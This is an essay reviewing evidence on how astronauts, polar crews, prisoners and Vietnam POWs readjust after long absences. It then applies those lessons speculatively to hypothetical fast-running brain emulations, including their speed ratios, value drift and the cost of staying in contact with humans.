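Health and confidence make it easier to get and keep a job, so employment may be a result of readjustment as well as a cause. Expeditioners about to return in 2020 worried about finding work, according to InPsych, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *Separation Guide* has a chapter on returning to work. The Navy's winterers did not have this worry because they still had their jobs.

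### Preparing the people at home

Advice for families is meant to prevent quarrels over roles, which astronauts' families also face. The Australian programme warns expeditioners and their families that they may have to renegotiate who does what. Its *Separation Guide* has separate sections on children and on single expeditioners. This fits the finding that the factors before and after the stay that predict adjustment differ between people with partners and single people.

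The Australian Antarctic Program starts preparing family and friends long before an expeditioner returns. It asks them, in its *Message for family and friends of expeditioners*, to think about how they will handle the disruption when the expeditioner leaves and again on their return, and who could help with the lawn or the school run. A liaison officer answers families' questions, and the programme's psychologist has held a webinar on separation.

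Some of Van Puyvelde and colleagues' interviewees wanted information sessions like these for their own families. The topics they mentioned were how often to call, how much to tell each other and what to do about bad news from home. The need seems real, but nobody in these sources compared families who received advice with families who didn't. The programme invites readers to comment on its guide, and their comments can improve the text, but they don't show whether the guide affects homecomings.

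### A planned return, followed for decades

The United States prepared carefully for the return of its prisoners of war from Vietnam. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, says planning began in 1972, before anyone knew when the men would be free. Most came home in early 1973 in what the Defense Department called Operation Homecoming. According to HistoryNet, this five-year programme included the flights home, physical and mental health checks, and help for the men to resume their old lives or start new ones.

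Albano, Raza and colleagues count 662 military prisoners who returned, 566 of them in Operation Homecoming, in *A Summary of the 42-year Follow-up of Vietnam Prisoners of War*. The Army and Air Force ended their medical follow-up in 1978, as planned, but the Navy continued. It had approved a comparison group in 1976 of 138 men, matched to 138 former prisoners from the Navy and Marine Corps. *Does Wartime Captivity Affect Late-life Mental Health?* used questionnaires that 292 former prisoners completed nearly 30 years after their return.

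Vietnam prisoners of war (POWs) seem to have done remarkably well after their return. The U.S. Naval Institute's *What Can The Vietnam POWs Teach Today's Combat Veterans?* cites a study in which only 4% had long-term post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with over 30% of Vietnam veterans in general. The real difference is probably smaller, because the second figure may include everyone who ever had PTSD.

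*The Persistence of Combat-Related PTSD Among Male Vietnam War Veterans* (Spiro, Pless Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) provides a more cautious comparison, using survey answers from 507 combat veterans in 1984, 1998 and 2020. Of these men, 56% never met the criteria for PTSD, another 25% had symptoms that fluctuated below the threshold, and the remaining 19% had more serious patterns. They all belonged to a veterans' organization and had lived long enough to answer in 2020, so they may not be typical either.

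Earlier prisoners of war did much worse. *Forty-year follow-up of United States prisoners of war* reports psychiatric examinations of 188 men, 67% of whom had had PTSD at some time. Of those, 32% still had moderate symptoms or had not recovered at all. They made up about 21% of all the men examined, a fairer figure to compare with the 4%.

Planning is only one possible reason for the difference. Many of the Vietnam prisoners were officers and aircrew whom the services had already selected and trained. They came home to public celebration, and many could resume their military careers.

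The Navy's comparison group can't show whether the planned return helped. Its members had never been prisoners, so comparing them with the former prisoners shows how captivity and everything after it affected the men's health. The effect of the planned return can't be separated out, because all the former prisoners in Operation Homecoming received the same kind. The 96 men who came home separately may not be a fair comparison either, because they may have spent much less time in captivity. The follow-up may also have helped the men, since regular examinations can find problems early.

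### Which measures have the best evidence?

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradual return | One comparison of ships and planes | Perhaps less distress in the first months, with little difference later |
| 2 | Useful role at home | Outcomes of released lifers and a few holdouts | A possibly large benefit, but success may also lead to work |
| 3 | Contact during the absence | Reports from expeditioners and released prisoners | Probably smaller gaps and stronger relationships |
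| 4 | Company of other returnees | Interviews with released prisoners and polar crews | Practical help and encouragement |
| 5 | Preparation of the family | Life at home helps to predict adjustment; some crew members asked for it | Plausible, but indirect |
| 6 | Preparation before return | Mostly the wishes of people who felt unprepared | Plausible, particularly for skills |

These measures are ordered by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how much they help. Gradual return comes first only because researchers could compare people who returned by ship with people who returned by plane, and that evidence doesn't cover release from prison. The Vietnam programme combined several of these measures, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

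Some measures need less proof than others. An Antarctic programme can reasonably give families a booklet without waiting for a trial to test whether it works, because a booklet costs little and is unlikely to hurt anyone. A prison that delays a man's release until a halfway house has room takes away weeks or months of his freedom, so it should have much better evidence that a stay there will help.

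## What can these returns tell us about minds that run much faster than ours?

Astronauts, prisoners and holdouts all lived through their absence at the same pace as the people at home, but a fast enough brain emulation could live through decades while the people it knew lived through a week or two. An emulation's speed ratio is the number of years it experiences per calendar year, so an ordinary person's is 1.

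Nobody has emulated a human brain, and everything written about fast minds is conjecture.

### How to turn a brain into a program

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, divides brain emulation into two parts. Scanning would record how the brain's 86 billion neurons connect through some 170 trillion synapses, and how strongly. "Functionalization" would establish the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. With both, a computer could calculate what every neuron does next, and the model should react as the person would. The practical scanning methods slice up the brain, so the original person would have to die first.

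Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. An emulation without the rules for these slower changes couldn't learn or form new memories, so it would never drift away from humanity or readjust to anything. According to the memo, if the rules were slightly wrong, the result would probably be a recognizable person with altered emotions and personality, as after long use of a drug. Such a person might come back from a fast year with odd values, and it would be hard to tell whether the year or the software had caused them.

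The most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026 reproduces the basic movements of a worm and cannot learn. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons calls human-scale brain emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task". He guesses that the first one might come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

### Why an emulation could run fast

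In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. The passage *Scales* compares brains with electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron needs some 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. Even if a computer needed 10,000 switching steps to work out one neuron's response, the emulation could run a million times faster than a brain.

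Running a mind faster would cost more money. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory. Her owner therefore pays nearly twice as much per calendar hour for twice as much thinking.

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson estimates that these minds would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, far below the physical limit, and have a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century" before retiring to a slower speed. His book explains why they wouldn't run much slower or faster. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, so slower minds would see their jobs change before their careers were over. Faster minds would notice the delay in signals from colleagues. Even at 1,000 times human speed, minds would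 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality.

The 2026 memo gives a far lower figure, up to about five times human speed. An emulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of its own time, and all its chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. On 20,000 current AI chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 millionths of a second per step. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 millionths of a second, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times, each step can last only 10 millionths of a second, which is too short even for the neuron calculations.

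These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the memo is about hardware like today's and Hanson is imagining specialized machines that may be many decades away. But it matters a great deal which one applies. At five times human speed, a one-second wait for a reply would feel like a bad telephone line, and an absence as long as Onoda's would take almost six calendar years. The strange consequences of fast isolation arise only if somebody builds much faster hardware and chooses to run people on it at full speed.

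### A year apart in one working day

The conversions in this table are original calculations, not Hanson's. They divide each period by his ratio of 1,000.

| Period | Length for the person living it | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A typical stay on the space station | 6 months | 4.4 hours |
| Close to a year in Antarctica | 333 days | 8 hours |
| NASA's simulated Mars mission | 378 days | 9 hours |
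| A long prison sentence | 20 years | 7.3 days |
| Onoda's absence | 29 years | 10.6 days |
| The useful career that Hanson estimates | 100 years | 36.5 days |

The same multiplication applies to conversation. If a human takes one second to reply, the mind waits about 17 minutes. A three-second pause lasts 50 minutes, slightly longer than the email delay in NASA's Mars simulation. If the human sleeps for eight hours, the mind waits 333 days for a reply.

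Letters would work better. A human who wrote every ten minutes would reach the mind about once a week in its own time, and a few people taking turns could keep that up day and night. To match the eleven emails a day that James Spicer received in NASA's simulation, the writers would have to send one every eight seconds. A fast mind could have as much mail as a member of a Mars crew, but, like the crew, it couldn't have a live conversation with the people writing to it.

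Saying that a second "feels like" 17 minutes to an emulation assumes that the emulation feels anything. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and that its subjective time would be proportional to its computing speed. Even if they are wrong, staying in touch would still be a problem, because the emulation would behave like someone who had waited 17 minutes and remembered it.

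### This time home stands still

Onoda came back in 1974 with values he had learned by 1944, to a country that had changed almost beyond recognition. A fast mind would face the reverse, because it would have changed while home stayed nearly the same. After 29 years away in its own time, it would find people 11 days older, with the same phones and the same government.

The skill gap would therefore be small and unusual. The mind might have forgotten a good deal about home, such as a neighbour's name or what last week's meeting was about, but it wouldn't have to learn anything new. The simple model of catching up predicts almost no trouble, because it counts only the changes at home. Any value gap would have to come from how the mind had changed over 29 years. Studies suggest that adults' values are fairly stable, but the people in those studies kept living among others of their own speed.

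The closest match among the human returnees is the exchange student who came home after 11 months and was shocked to find everyone doing the same things as before. Schutz's argument about expectations also applies, perhaps more strongly than to any soldier. Suppose a woman says goodbye to her emulated husband after breakfast and he runs at full speed until the evening. She expects the man she spoke to that morning, but he hasn't heard her voice for most of a year. Unlike a prisoner's family, she has had little time to get used to his absence, and she may not have noticed it.

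### What writers on emulation expect

In a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy, Hanson wrote that an emulation with no connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide", though even crude eyes and fingers might make its life worth living. He thought many emulations would avoid alienation by living among tiny, familiar-looking houses and trees, under an artificial sun that rose about 260 times a day to suit their speed. He also wrote that minds might go mad, or become unable to learn, after a few hundred or thousand subjective years.

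In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that brain emulations that often talk to each other would choose similar speeds, and that those that often talk to humans would run near human speed. Two emulations at different speeds could still converse if the slower one temporarily moved to faster hardware. A biological human can't do this, so the fast mind would have to slow down.

By the time he wrote the book, Hanson expected whole cultures to form around particular speeds. He describes cities with separate regions for different speeds, each about eight times faster than the next, and suggests that emulations would visit other speed cultures as exotic destinations. The emulations' values would be closer to those of farmers than to those of people in rich countries today, with more weight on honour, hierarchy, religion and work. Humans would hardly change, and emulations would feel grateful to them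 but not respect them.

Hanson attributes these values mainly to poverty and competition, and very little to isolation. Emulations would copy themselves until wages barely covered the rent on their hardware, and poor societies tend to be stricter. If he is right, more contact with us wouldn't bring their values much closer to ours.

The book is also a limited guide to how fast minds and humans would get along. A generally admiring critic estimated in Econlib (2016) that only about 2% of it covers the lives of biological humans.

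Writers disagree about whether a growing gap in values would be bad. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason why the cultures of digital minds should drift at a very different rate from ours, after adjusting for their faster pace of change. They would still drift just as far in less calendar time. He thinks humans should accept this, provided the changes resemble those people would have gone through anyway.

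Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious and would prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, especially when those minds are more powerful. They also point out that if wars and revolutions happened as often in digital time as they historically have in human time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. If digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than ours, an upheaval that happened once a century by their clock would happen about ten times a year by ours.

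In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman noted that copies of one emulation might change their values as their experiences diverged. He was more worried that competition could reward risky alterations to the software and leave a population with "quite inhuman values". He suggested choosing and testing the first emulations carefully.

Some recent proposals would require fast-running minds to stay in touch with human values as part of their work. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, discusses a plan to emulate alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what humans want, and run them faster. The plan appeals partly because an emulated human might be easier to trust than an artificial system. But a team that worked at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar month would live through about 82 years. A concern in the 2026 memo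 is that even a perfect emulation might not remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

### Sixty days of whose time?

Suppose a returning mind needs 60 days to readjust. This is a round number for the calculation, and many human returnees need much longer. While a human readjusts, the people around him also have 60 days to get used to him. They would have much less time to get used to a fast mind, because it would live through its 60 days in a fraction of theirs.

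If the mind needs 60 days of its own time to readjust, it could be ready in about an hour and a half of our time. If it needs 60 days of human company and stays at full speed, it would live through about 164 years while readjusting, far longer than it had been away, and would spend most of that time waiting for people to finish speaking. These figures are also original calculations.

Human evidence suggests that some recovery depends on a person's own time, at least for moods and for reactions to life in a small crew. Astronauts' concern for their companions began to recover while they were still in orbit, without any help from people on Earth. Polar crews who sailed home reported less distress two months later than those who flew, perhaps because the voyage gave them a week or more to themselves.

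Relationships are different because the other people still live at human speed. The family of one man released from a life sentence didn't trust him until his second or third year at home. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, two years of being watched by a human family would last 2,000 years at its own pace. It could do many trustworthy things in that time, but the family could see only a tiny fraction of them, and reading a log of the rest is a poor substitute for living with someone.

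The obvious solution is for the mind to slow down to human speed. At ten times that speed, 60 days of company would last about 20 months for the mind. A Gizmodo article on the ethics of emulation, which draws on the work of Anders Sandberg, raises the question of whether an emulation should have a right to run in real time so that it can interact properly with non-digital society. Such a right would protect the mind from being kept fast against its will, which would impose a long period of solitary confinement in little real time.

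But a mind that slows down to keep in touch with humans will lose touch with any friends who stay fast. While it spends 60 days with humans, they live through 164 years. When it returns, they will have finished their careers, and its skills and manners will be more than a century out of date. A whole community could avoid this by slowing down together, as long as no competing community stayed fast.

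### What regular contact would cost

A less drastic arrangement is to slow down briefly and often. Suppose a mind runs at 1,000 times human speed but stops at regular intervals for an hour's conversation at human speed. Its average speed ratio is then:

average speed = (P + 1) / (P/1000 + 1)

Here P is the number of hours the mind experiences between conversations, and the 1 is the hour it spends talking. The top line is the total time the mind experiences, and the bottom line is the calendar time this takes. The formula and the results below are not from any of the writers on emulation.

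| Time the mind experiences between conversations | Average speed ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 |
| 1 week | 145 |
| 30 days | 419 |
| 1 year | 898 |

Suppose a mind runs about a thousand times faster than ours but slows to our speed to talk with a human. If it talks for an hour in each week it experiences, as station astronauts do with their families, it loses nearly six sevenths of its average speed. This is also tiring for the human, who has to start a new conversation every 70 minutes with someone who has lived through another week. Talking for an hour a year reduces the mind's average speed by only a tenth, but Antarctic winterers get far more contact than that.

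This lost work gives employers a reason to cut conversations, and Hanson expects strong competition. If two firms run otherwise identical teams and one allows weekly talks with humans, the other gets nearly seven times as much work done per calendar day. Contact would therefore probably survive only where it helped the work or a rule required it.

### Minds that humans could pause or reset

Emulations could prevent a gap in ways that no human returnee can. An emulation could pause whenever its human friend was asleep, so that it wouldn't experience the night as 333 days of silence. It could also return to an earlier state. Shulman describes an organization that replaces its workers after a short period with fresh copies of the same saved mind, which stops their loyalties from drifting.

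Resetting a fast mind to an earlier saved copy would work well because human society barely changes while the mind runs. A copy saved in the morning would still know nearly everything it needed about society that evening. A reset would have been useless to Onoda, who had trouble because he came back much like a copy saved in 1944.

Resetting a mind to an earlier save also has serious drawbacks. The mind loses everything it has learned and everyone it has met since the save, and some people would call this killing it. The reset closes every gap in values, but it also erases any improvement in them. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* describes how whoever controls a virtual environment could reset an entire community if, say, a new religion became dominant. The essay calls this disturbing because it could keep an authoritarian regime in place for a very long time, though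 the same method could protect human rights.

### Does the comparison hold?

A major objection to this comparison is that fast minds might not be isolated. Ito and Minagawa had only each other, and a winter crew may number a dozen. Hanson imagines dense cities of emulations, where a mind could marry, change jobs and argue about politics without ever meeting a human. An emulation who left such a city to visit humans would be more like an emigrant's great-grandchild visiting the old country than a man coming out of a forest, and might find the visit interesting without wanting to fit in.

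Unlike human returnees, faster minds would also be more powerful than the society they came back to. Every group of human returnees faced a much stronger society, which could put them on parole or decide whether they got a pension, so they had to do most of the adjusting. In Hanson's scenario, faster minds are richer, have higher status and win arguments because they have more time to think. If they and humans disagreed about values, humans would probably have to give way, and no study of returnees covers that situation.

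Fast minds might not want anything from the people they had left. A released prisoner needs a home and a job, and usually hopes for some affection. These needs can hurt him, but they also keep him in contact with people who live differently. A fast mind with its own income and friends would lack that pressure to stay in contact.

None of this has to be true at first. Hanson pointed out in a 1994 article that the first emulations would mostly work with humans, on physical processes that run at human pace, so extreme speed might not be worth paying for. Humans might also keep tight control of digital minds for a time, which he thinks could prevent them from forming separate cultures with their own values. Their position would then be more like a prisoner's than a ruler's, and the evidence on release after decades of control would become more relevant.

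The argument for using the human evidence is that an emulation is, by design, a copy of a human mind. An accurate copy will start with the same needs and the same habit of expecting home to be as it remembers. The first small teams of fast researchers would resemble a winter crew in several ways, since a few selected people would work together for a year or more with little outside contact. It would be reasonable to expect some friction among them and some awkwardness afterwards, and to measure their values before they began. Lowering their speed in steps would also be an easy way to arrange a gradual return, the measure with the best evidence among polar crews.

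The argument is much weaker for long absences. No human has been away for 164 years, and a brain might respond to its second century in ways we couldn't predict from its first. Numbers from human studies, such as how many months distress lasts, also help little until we know whether they depend on the returnee's own time or on the time he spends with others.

Emulation would make that question easier to answer. Researchers could copy a willing person, run one copy fast and alone for a subjective year, and keep the other at human speed among friends. The slower copy would be a better comparison group than the Navy or any prison study has had, because both copies would start with identical values and memories. The fast copy would finish its year in under nine hours, but researchers would have to wait a full year to give the other copy the same questionnaire.
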